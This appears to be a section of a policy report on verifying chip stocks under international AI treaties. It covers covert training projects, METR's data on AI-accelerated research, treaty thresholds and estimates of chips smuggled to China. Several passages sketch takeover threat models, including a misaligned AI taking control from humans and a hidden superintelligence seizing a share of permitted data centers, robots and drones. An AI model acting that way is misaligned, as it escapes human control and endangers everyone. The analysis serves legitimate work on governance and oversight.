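Real data on automated research could narrow the range for a. The best so far come from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

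Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but warned that this number was very uncertain. METR's broader estimate of the speedup was a factor of about 2, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3. The staff mostly used the models as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

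At face value, AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If compute for experiments otherwise grew as before, the model gives 1.7 = L^(1 − a), where L is now the factor by which AI multiplied the company's research labor. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If L is 12, a is about 0.8, and if L is 3, a is about 0.5. For the project with 1.5 million H100e, these values of a give catch-up times of about 18 and 8 years respectively, compared with 11 in the plan.

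There is little reason to prefer the higher value. METR treated the employees' answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that took little thought, and a faster employee does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. The 1.7 is also doubtful, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make progress in other periods look faster by comparison.

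Outsiders also can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing the causes of the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." If he is right, methods matter a great deal, and a covert project would want that roadmap, which Plan A would publish, more than extra chips.

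METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic has plenty of chips, though, and a company with few is in a different position. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that a shortage of AI chips was what held China back, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He wanted 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. OpenAI planned to give its automated research "intern" about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total.

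None of this measures what fully automated research would do. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, find empirical support for rapid movement toward automated AI research but call its effect on the pace of capabilities less clear. That is a fair description of the evidence, which does not rule out a value of 0.5 for a. At that value, the plan's median covert project beats the deadline.

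### What a covert project learns from others

The model so far assumes that the covert project works alone, which no real follower does. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Under the model's rule that ten times the compute gives five times the speed, a country with a sixteenth of the compute would work at about a seventh of the speed and fall about 20 months further behind over two years. Chinese companies did not fall that far behind, partly because they could learn from American models and publications and use American chips.

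One of Plan A's authors has estimated how much would leak to a covert project under three levels of secrecy. He assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from training compute, whose results are stored in the weights. The share that leaks is therefore

total leaked = 0.5 × (algorithms and data leaked) + 0.5 × (weights leaked).

| Secrecy regime | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total leaked | Safety information the public gets |
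|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

(The published version labels the 67, 47 and 14 percent as shares "defended," but the totals only come out if they are the shares that leak.)

Plan A recommends total research transparency, under which companies publish their training code and algorithms but protect the weights and some data. Under filtered transparency, selected auditors and researchers would live and work cut off from outside networks for long periods and pass on only safety information that the parties had agreed to release. Algorithmic security would cut them off almost completely. Plan A accepts the larger leak because total transparency would let regulators, outside scientists and rival companies check one another's work, and it argues that this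 openness would greatly improve decisions about safety.

Under the deal, the open companies spread one year's progress over eleven years, and some of that progress leaks to the covert project. If 38 percent leaks, the project has to produce only the other 62 percent itself, so it keeps pace if it could have made all of the progress alone within 11 / 0.62 years, or about 18 years. If 7 percent leaks, it would need to be able to do so within about 12 years.

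AI 2040's rule converts those times into chip counts. If the leading company has 50 million chips, a covert project would need about 820,000 H100e to reach superintelligence by 2040 under total research transparency, 1.1 million under filtered transparency and 1.5 million under algorithmic security. These figures are candidates for this activity's significant quantity. The strictest secrecy raises the requirement by less than a factor of two compared with total transparency. If the leading company has 8.6 million chips, the same calculation gives only 140,000 to 250,000, so the size of the leading company makes more difference than the secrecy regime.

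The median Chinese project, at 1.5 million H100e, reaches the threshold even under the strictest regime. The project in the scenario's branch falls short of the threshold with the larger leader but easily passes it with the smaller one. The calculation may overstate the covert project's progress, because the project will spend some of its effort discovering things that later leak anyway. It also ignores the possibility that inspectors find the project in its third year.

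This helps explain why the same author still puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at around 20 percent, even though limited compute is supposed to slow such projects. His figure includes cases in which the project is only on course to overtake and so forces the open companies to speed up. He thinks either government may well not attempt a significant covert project. His estimate already allows for that and for detection, which suggests he doesn't regard a large hidden project as harmless.

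A co-author of the scenario is more worried about the deal collapsing than about a covert project winning. He estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the deal breaks down or deteriorates significantly in its first ten years. He expects that outcome to be slightly better than a covert project winning, by a factor of about 1.3, but not by enough to offset its higher probability.

### Stored-up compute and banned techniques

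Tom Davidson's objection in the Forethought critique concerns chips that inspectors know about. Plan A slows software from about 2030, but the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, which Davidson calls "dry tinder." By the scenario's own rule, if the deal broke down in 2033, the intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster than it would have in 2030. In 2040 it would run about 600 times faster, so a process that might have lasted a year could be over in a day.

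The plan would also let banned techniques accumulate. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could adopt all the banned ones almost at once. A covert project could use them without openly breaking the deal, because nobody can check whether a hidden data center obeys a ban. In the leakage calculation, the covert project may therefore gain more from the published research than companies operating openly do.

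Plan A addresses this problem by letting each side destroy the other's chips. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other side. Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect a violation within days, or that anyone could destroy the chips quickly enough. Above all, he doubts that a government would order the destruction, because it would lose its own data centers in return, along with much of the economy that depended on them.

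Davidson leans toward the opposite plan, which would ban new chips and factories and let software improve slowly. Its weakness is that better software leaks to covert projects, which Plan A tries to avoid. He would reduce the leak with tighter security, algorithms that only work at large scale, and software that runs badly on chips outside the legitimate projects. One of Plan A's authors thinks a version that limits compute is worth studying and would be easier to enforce.

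An inventory would clearly be easier in Davidson's version. The covert project's 500,000 chips are 1 in 400 of a stock of 200 million. If the stock grew a hundredfold, to 20 billion, they would be 1 in 40,000, and by the 3.3σ rule the count would have to be accurate to about 1 part in 130,000. The authors acknowledge that a larger stock makes verification harder, though tracking new chips from the factory would confine the search to the old ones.

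### The comparison with a human brain

Another objection is that the calculation assumes today's inefficient methods. A reader of the plan estimated that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second (one petaFLOP per second), which is the speed of one H100. On that estimate, the median covert project would have the raw capacity of at least 1.5 million brains. It could simulate one brain at 100 times normal speed, giving it 25 years of experience in three months, and then train 10,000 copies in different specialties. Running all the copies at that speed would take one million fully used H100s, out of the project's 1.5 million or more.

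One of the authors replied that the argument supports their plan, which holds algorithms back for this reason, and that the 1.5 million figure did not account for detection. The reader also asked what would stop a secret project from reinventing the techniques that everyone else had agreed not to use, which is harder to answer. Slowing open research gives a covert project fewer techniques to copy, but with over 100,000 AI researchers it could develop its own.

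Nobody knows how to write a program that learns as efficiently as a brain, and the figure of one petaFLOP per second is only an estimate. We therefore can't use the comparison to set a significant quantity, but it does show that no known law keeps *a* in the formula high. The covert project is slow because current research needs many large experiments, and a better learning algorithm could change that.

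In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, another commenter thought someone would probably discover and publish such an algorithm, and wanted to restrict publication to researchers with security clearances. Kokotajlo replied that this would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. He was open to it if the political will appeared. Someone else pointed out that American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories would both learn of the algorithm, and either government could then run it in secret. Another commenter played down the danger, arguing that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute.

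### When the deal begins

The model's other large assumption is that a year of the leader's work remains when the deal starts. After METR's findings, Plan A's authors expect less time. Plan A co-author Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI system that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*. The newsletter's writer finds the change reasonable but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat below half. Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

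If AI took over the research in 2027, a deal in 2029 would come too late to keep automated researchers out of a covert project. A government that already had their weights, or stole them, could immediately run them on its hidden chips. AI 2040 describes covert projects as much more worrying if the deal begins deep in an intelligence explosion. If three months of the leader's work remained instead of twelve, every catch-up time would fall to a quarter. Without any leaks, the scenario's 500,000 H100e would then need about 6 years instead of 25, and the median project about 3 instead of 12.

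An earlier deal would leave fewer chips to hide, but the leading companies would also have fewer. Half a percent of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count is about 100,000. That is more than a ninth of OpenAI's research fleet at the end of 2025, and by the authors' rule, those chips would take four and a half years to do a year of OpenAI's research.

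## Absolute danger or catching up in two treaty designs

How dangerous a hidden stock of chips is may depend on what everyone else is allowed to build. A treaty could halt the frontier, so that a covert project is the only one still advancing, or let the frontier advance under supervision, so that the covert project has to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed draft of a halt, uses an absolute standard. Plan A, the most detailed plan for managed growth, relies much more on the gap between the covert project and everyone else.

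### How the drafters of the halt chose their thresholds

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires inspectors to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Members of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wrote the draft and explained these numbers in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

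They would prefer to limit what a model can do. Like Al Ramiah and colleagues, they chose compute limits instead because these apply before a dangerous model exists. A developer can estimate the number of operations before a training run starts, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check that number.

The drafters want the world to have the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. To find that limit, they would need to know how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and they say nobody knows. Developers have scaling laws, formulas that predict how well a larger model will guess the next fragment of text. But predicting what the model can do also requires translating that score into test results, and test results into real abilities, which is notoriously hard. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data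 stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

The drafters therefore describe the upper threshold as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty starts. They are also betting that the lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, will be too little even with newly invented, illegal methods. Above that threshold, inspectors would check the training code against a list of approved methods, so a developer who used an illegal method on monitored chips would have to stay below it. The drafters acknowledge that large hidden clusters would escape both limits.

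The drafters chose low numbers partly because the frontier may already be close to something dangerous. Some developers say they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The drafters also expect the treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and methods will improve in the meantime. They compare the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

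Other considerations favored higher thresholds. Large runs are easier to detect than small ones, and a very low threshold would catch hobbyists by accident. The drafters set the lower threshold high enough to spare hobbyists but gave little weight to ease of detection.

The upper threshold is well below the lines in existing law. A reader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post pointed out that the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP and that California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. The reader thought those figures were based more on politics than on safety. The treaty would also be stricter than either law because it would forbid training runs above its threshold, while the laws only impose duties on developers above theirs.

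The drafters also consider whether the threshold should prevent superintelligence or stop anyone from passing the current frontier. Someone worried about unemployment might want to stop all progress, since even slightly better models could eliminate many jobs. The drafters mainly want to prevent superintelligence, which is an absolute standard. They hope the unacceptable level of capability is above today's best models but don't know how far, so they cap new models below the frontier as a precaution. If they knew where the danger began, they could set a higher cap.

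Another reader objected that enforceability should be central. A superintelligence might take only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 running at full speed could do in about 28 hours. No inspector could prevent that, so the reader wanted a plan that didn't depend on preventing it. This is a weakness of an absolute standard, because the dangerous amount of compute could be so small that no tolerance would be strict enough.

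### Sixteen chips and two thousand years

One reader thought the draft's limit of 16 H100e outside monitored sites was a bit too low. At 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would take them

5 × 10^26 / (8 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 1,980 years. The reader argued that runs of this size haven't caused a catastrophe, so the treaty should allow smaller ones. He or she proposed a cluster that would need about 50 years to match today's frontier, even with methods ten times as efficient. That works out at about 64 H100s.

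A member of the drafting team replied that the difference came mostly from the cap, because the draft forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the reader's figure. The team member also recommended assuming 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' speed. With both changes, 16 H100s would reach the cap in about two years, and the reader's 64 in six months.

The arithmetic on both sides is correct. The reader and the drafters both apply an absolute standard, but the reader treats existing models as proof that runs of their size are safe, while the drafters treat them as a sign that danger may be near. The reader's allowance for better methods is probably too small. If methods improved threefold each year, the rate the drafters cite, they would become ten times as efficient in about two years, unless the treaty's ban on research slowed that improvement.

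The drafters also chose 16 for practical reasons. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. The drafters expect clusters of 10,000 H100e to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They consider even a limit of 16 challenging, but say it might have to fall to 8.

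The limit applies to each cluster, which the draft defines as chips in one place, chips with fast connections between them, or chips that work together over a network. A country could therefore have any number of separate lots of 16 H100e. Five thousand such lots would contain 80,000 H100e, enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP run in a year if somebody illegally connected them. An absolute standard also needs a limit on the total number of chips outside monitored sites, which the draft doesn't set. According to the draft, few such chips are likely to remain once the larger clusters are registered.

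### Registration deadlines and the chips that remain

The draft's appendix gives deadlines for finding and registering clusters of each size. It also shows how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the 10^24 cap with 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization.

| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
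| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 H100e | 32 years | None |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time the owner could finish a first forbidden run. These deadlines match that time more closely than the IAEA's deadlines match conversion time, the nuclear equivalent. They also don't depend on what chips or models anyone else has, as expected of an absolute standard. However, the treaty's text is stricter than this schedule and gives governments only 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100e.

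The drafters don't expect to find every chip. In a post about covert projects, a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 cap in about three days, and 500,000 in under an hour and a half. The team member still thinks the unmonitored stock would probably be too small to be a major concern, and would shrink as chips wore out.

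These statements are consistent only if the drafters fear something other than a hidden run just above the cap. Their real significant quantity would then be the number of chips needed to reach superintelligence while a research ban holds back better methods. That number is probably much larger than 79 H100-years, but they give no figure.

The post discusses one way to get a figure. International authorities could run a closely supervised project with as many chips as they think a covert project has, and see how far it gets. The author has mixed feelings about this. It resembles hiring hackers to test a company's defenses, but a successful test would build the system that the treaty exists to prevent.

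### The same hidden stock in a growing world

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, permitted compute keeps rising, so a fixed hidden stock falls further behind every year. A covert project's 500,000 H100e would equal about 29 percent of the 1.7 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but 1 percent of the 50 million that a dominant company might use for research in 2029.

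The next table compares the 500,000 with three world totals. The first is roughly today's stock, the second is Plan A's figure for the start of 2029, and the third is a hundred times larger. The last column shows how many hidden chips the parties would accept if they set the tolerance at 0.25 percent of the total.

| World stock of H100e | 500,000 as a share | Share inspectors must account for to rule out 500,000 | Hidden chips at a tolerance of 0.25% |
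|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2.5% | 97.5% | 50,000 |
| 200 million | 0.25% | 99.75% | 500,000 |
| 20 billion | 0.0025% | 99.9975% | 50 million |

The third column shows why Plan A expects verification to become harder as the stock grows. Even if inspectors track new chips from the factory, losing a tiny fraction of them adds up when factories make billions.

A catch-up standard avoids this by letting the tolerance grow with the permitted frontier. But the tolerance can then reach fifty million hidden H100e, enough to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 14 hours. Anyone who accepts that number has to believe that a project of this size is harmless as long as the rest of the world has 400 times as many chips.

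The halt proposal rejects the view that inspectors can ignore old chips because new ones will soon far outnumber them. It says that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips," and not just from their share of the total.

### Why the danger might be absolute

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. If one becomes capable enough to take control from humans, it doesn't matter much whether its developer was ahead of its competitors or behind them. The same is true of a model that can help somebody make a pandemic virus, since the virus would spread even if other developers had better models.

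A reader of the post on covert projects described a Latin American drug cartel that collects unwanted chips and recruits researchers who have lost their jobs. The cartel would be far behind any government, so a catch-up standard would treat it as harmless, but an absolute standard would count its chips as much as anyone's. The author took the example seriously but expected fewer unwanted chips, because the halt lets people keep running existing models on monitored hardware. The author also thought that governments could obstruct a cartel as they obstruct terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that few people have the necessary skills.

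Supporters of managed growth could reply that the leading projects would have better AI systems and could use them for defense. The halt's drafters doubt that this would be enough. They suggest that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favor the attacker. In computer security, defenders might eventually fix all the important weaknesses, but AI systems able to attack could arrive before they finish.

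An absolute standard also has the practical advantage that the parties don't need to know how good their rivals' secret models are. However, they still need to know where the danger begins, and the drafters of the halt admit that nobody knows this.

### Why the gap might matter more

Military advantage depends on what the other side has. Suppose a government secretly trains a model as good as one its rival has used openly for two years. The rival has had that time to learn what such a model can do, and now has a better one for finding intruders and repairing weak software. The government would have risked sanctions, or an attack on its data centers, for little in return. A catch-up standard therefore also gives some indication of whether a government would be tempted to cheat.

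The parties can also estimate the gap more easily than the point at which AI becomes dangerous in itself. If the leading projects are under inspection, inspectors know how many chips those projects used for their models and can test what the models do. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no comparable data on how many chips one would take.

However, a small lead may not stay small once AI systems do most AI research. A catch-up standard also depends on the leaders turning their lead into working defenses, which takes time and political will as well as better models. And the standard works badly against anyone who doesn't care about the military balance, such as a terrorist group.

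The choice of standard depends on what the parties to the agreement fear. Someone who fears an AI takeover or a pandemic should use an absolute standard unless there is good evidence that defenses work, while someone who fears that a rival state will gain a military advantage should use a catch-up standard. Two governments could sign the same treaty because of different fears, and would then disagree about how serious it was that 100,000 chips were missing.

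### A hundred thousand hidden chips in 2040

The two standards conflicted directly when a reader of Plan A asked why the governments didn't dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips. In the reader's version of a halt, the governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories, and the machines that make the factories' equipment. This goes further than the Scher draft, which would let monitored factories keep making chips.

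One of Plan A's authors thought the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, but raised a problem. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain a lot in a world without new chips. By 2040, such a project might have improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 since 2030, while everyone else had made no progress. It could then be a few years from automating AI research, and a few more from superintelligence. The author didn't think the outcome was obvious either way.

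The numbers support the claim about the gap. With methods 10 to 100 times as efficient as those of 2030, a project with 100,000 chips would do the work of 1 to 10 million chips in 2030, and no rival would have a newer model. In a world with 20 billion chips, the same project would have one chip in 200,000.

The reader was less worried, partly because governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip industry would probably not want a covert project. If one tried anyway, the reader thought there was an over 70 percent chance that spies would discover it, and that other countries would then probably bomb it. The reader also thought that most chips break after about five years of use. If so, most chips hidden in 2030 would have broken by 2040 unless the project had kept many switched off as spares. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also expects hidden chips to wear out but knows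 of no good estimate of how long that takes.

The reader argues that Plan A might be more vulnerable to a covert project than a world without advanced chips or robots. In that world, a secretly built superintelligence would first have to build factories, which other countries would probably notice. Under Plan A, the world would already be full of data centers, robots and drones, and a hidden system smarter than the permitted ones might find a way to seize a few percent of them.

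If that is right, a large permitted industry protects against a covert project only until the project builds something smarter than the permitted systems. After that, the industry becomes something to capture. The claim that 100,000 chips confer little advantage under Plan A therefore holds if the project stays behind. The estimates for automated research make that likely, unless someone finds a much better algorithm.

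Another participant questioned whether fear would prevent cheating, since each government could still gain power from a model somewhat more capable than the treaty allowed. If both became more afraid of AI, they would agree on a lower cap and then have the same temptation to exceed it. The reader replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they could gain by cheating. The other participant accepted this but pointed out that honor and transparency affect whether governments obey the cap, while fear affects where they set it.

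Fear could help deter a government from building a superintelligence, because the government would have no use for one it expected to escape its control. But it could still want a model just above the cap, and a catch-up standard measures that temptation.

### Fifty thousand chips per country

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which capped compute by country and divided other countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips without a national limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy essentially none. Each remaining country could buy up to 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 units each. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before most of it was due to take effect.

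The caps applied to legal purchases, so they were more like a treaty cap than a tolerance for missing chips. But officials still had to decide how much compute was too much for someone else to have, and the numbers they chose suggest which standard they had in mind.

The cap would have been far too high as an absolute limit on dangerous training. A country that pooled its 50,000 H100s could have completed a 10^25 FLOP run, the size of the leading models of 2024, in about six days, and Grok 4's training run in less than ten months. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the country could have trained a model of that size itself in about two months.

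The allowance makes more sense as a catch-up limit than as a limit based on absolute danger. It was fixed for three years, during which American companies were expected to build much larger clusters. Approved American cloud companies could place up to 7 percent of their AI compute in any one of the capped countries, so that limit would have risen as their total compute grew. Approved foreign companies had allowances that grew over time, to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. If the limits were based on absolute danger, growth in the leading companies' compute would not be a reason to raise them.

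Officials also justified the rule by citing weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which are absolute dangers. They may have hoped that the security conditions for approved companies would address these dangers. But the size and growth of the allowances suggest that they mainly wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead.

### Taking the smaller quantity

The parties could also calculate a significant quantity under each standard and use the smaller one.

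This comparison uses 820,000 H100e as the absolute quantity, which is what a covert project would need to reach superintelligence by 2040 if all research were public and the leading company had 50 million chips. This figure describes a fixed endpoint, though it isn't purely absolute because it allows for what the project learns from others. The catch-up quantity assumes that the largest permitted training run occupies 0.5 percent of the world's chips for a year, in line with the guesses for GPT-6 Astra. The last column applies the 3.3σ rule.

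| World stock of H100e | Absolute quantity | Catch-up quantity | Smaller of the two | Largest acceptable standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 820,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.15% of the stock |
| 200 million | 820,000 | 1 million | 820,000 | 0.12% |
| 20 billion | 820,000 | 100 million | 820,000 | 0.0012% |

Under managed growth, the catch-up quantity is smaller, and so sets the tolerance, until the world has about 164 million chips. After that, the absolute quantity sets it, and the count has to become steadily more accurate. If the leading company had only 8.6 million chips, the absolute quantity would be 140,000 and would start to set the tolerance at 28 million chips, not far above today's stock. The hybrid therefore helps Plan A's inspectors little, because it stops the tolerance from growing just as growth begins to make the count difficult.

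Under a halt, the permitted frontier stays fixed, so the number of chips needed to catch up stays at about 100,000, apart from the effect of better algorithms. That number is also smaller than the number needed to reach absolute danger if superintelligence takes more chips than today's best models. The drafters' precaution of staying below the frontier follows the same logic. They can't tell where absolute danger begins, so they use the known frontier as a substitute.

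Plan A could object that the absolute quantity should rise as safety research and defenses improve. That is reasonable in principle, but the parties should require evidence that the defenses work before raising the quantity. Otherwise a government with many hidden chips would have an incentive to claim that the danger had fallen.

The rule is also only as reliable as its lower estimate. If one party insists that a superintelligence might take only 10^20 FLOP, the smaller quantity is effectively zero and no count can enforce it. Misuse causes the same problem because it can lower the absolute quantity to a few dozen chips under either design, and the evidence for this is much better.

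## How many chips real counts miss

A tolerance is useful only if inspectors can tell when somebody has exceeded it. Nobody has yet counted chips for a treaty, but researchers have used public sources to estimate how many chips reached China illegally, who owns the rest and where they are. The errors in these estimates give a rough idea of the smallest number of missing chips that a count could detect today.

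### The chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, China would have obtained more AI compute from smugglers than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

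Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at both points. For the first estimate, it listed a dozen diversion cases from American indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of this total. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it imported.

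Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and divided it by the share of smuggling that comes to light:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that is real and arrived / share detected.

The diversion estimate of 530,000 H100e uses a central guess that 25 percent of smuggling is detected. Together, these figures imply that roughly 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 remained after the reductions. With the same 130,000, the total would be 1.3 million if only 10 percent of smuggling is detected and about 160,000 if 80 percent is.

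Epoch AI made its second estimate, of resale, by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* nearly 100 stores. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for that year and between 20 and 200 for 2025, each usually selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

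Epoch AI combined the two sides using a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI averaged the results from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities. The published range is the spread of these averages.

### How far to trust the estimate

The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion, about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, about 33 percent. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to uncover than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments. That is plausible but hard to check, because there is no data on smugglers who are never caught.

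The averaging also makes the range look too narrow. When one estimate comes out high in the simulation and the other low, their average falls in between, so extreme totals become rare. The published lower end of 290,000 is above the lower ends of both estimates, 180,000 and 230,000. The narrower range would be justified if the two estimates had unrelated errors, but five cases appear in both lists and some of the same chips may have been counted twice. If Epoch AI had pooled the two simulations instead of averaging them, the range would have run from about 200,000 to about 2 million.

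Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors think most of the equipment went to China, but the indictment explicitly alleges this for only $510 million worth of servers.

Two other public estimates are similar to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100e through 2025. The ChinaTalk estimate starts from the think tank's, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from the think tank too, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

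Document searches alone find very little. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. Its search of trade data for 2023 to 2025 found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, which is about half a percent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings are almost certainly an understatement.

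### What 660,000 H100e could do

In a year at 40 percent utilization, the median smuggled stock could do

660,000 × 1.26 × 10^22 ≈ 8.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

This is enough for more than 16 training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. The low estimate of 290,000 H100e would be enough for seven runs, and the high estimate of 1.6 million would be enough for 40. Training with 8-bit numbers would double the number of runs in each case.

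The smuggled chips are also comparable to the largest individual data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis that is currently the largest, has 1.475 million H100e. At the end of 2025, the largest site Epoch AI had identified held about 470,000 H100e, less than the median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China.

But the smuggled chips are spread among many buyers. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The buyers include universities and private companies, so most of these chips are probably used for ordinary work. The simplifying assumption that a government can use all its country's hidden chips together is therefore especially doubtful for these chips.

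### Known owners and known locations

For chips sold legally, the best public count starts from the manufacturers' sales. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think a better search could trace much of the 4.5 million, and they estimate, without a count, that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

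They call these units chips, but the 20.2 million is almost certainly in H100e, because Epoch AI gives the same number in H100e as the world total for the end of March 2026. The difference matters when inspectors count physical chips. Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 smuggled H100e are only about 466,000 chips, because many of those smuggled in 2025 were faster than an H100.

Most of the 3.36 million chips with smaller or unknown owners should be easy to explain. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, scientific laboratories and businesses that run their own AI. Smuggled chips are probably in this group too, since Epoch AI leaves them out of its main figure for China and their first recorded buyers were outside China. Adding the 660,000 smuggled chips to the million unaccounted for would therefore probably count many chips twice.

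An error in the count can be as large as the gap the count is meant to reveal. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its researchers found in April 2026 that they had not properly subtracted the cloud company Oracle's chips from the "other" category. The mistake had added about a million H100e, or 5 percent, to the world total, so inspectors who relied on that figure would have been looking for chips that did not exist.

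Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By the end of March 2026, Epoch AI had located 26 percent. Its *Methodology* now puts the share at 45 percent as of November 6, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent. Outsiders using satellite images and building permits roughly tripled their coverage in a year, but they probably still haven't located more than half of the compute.

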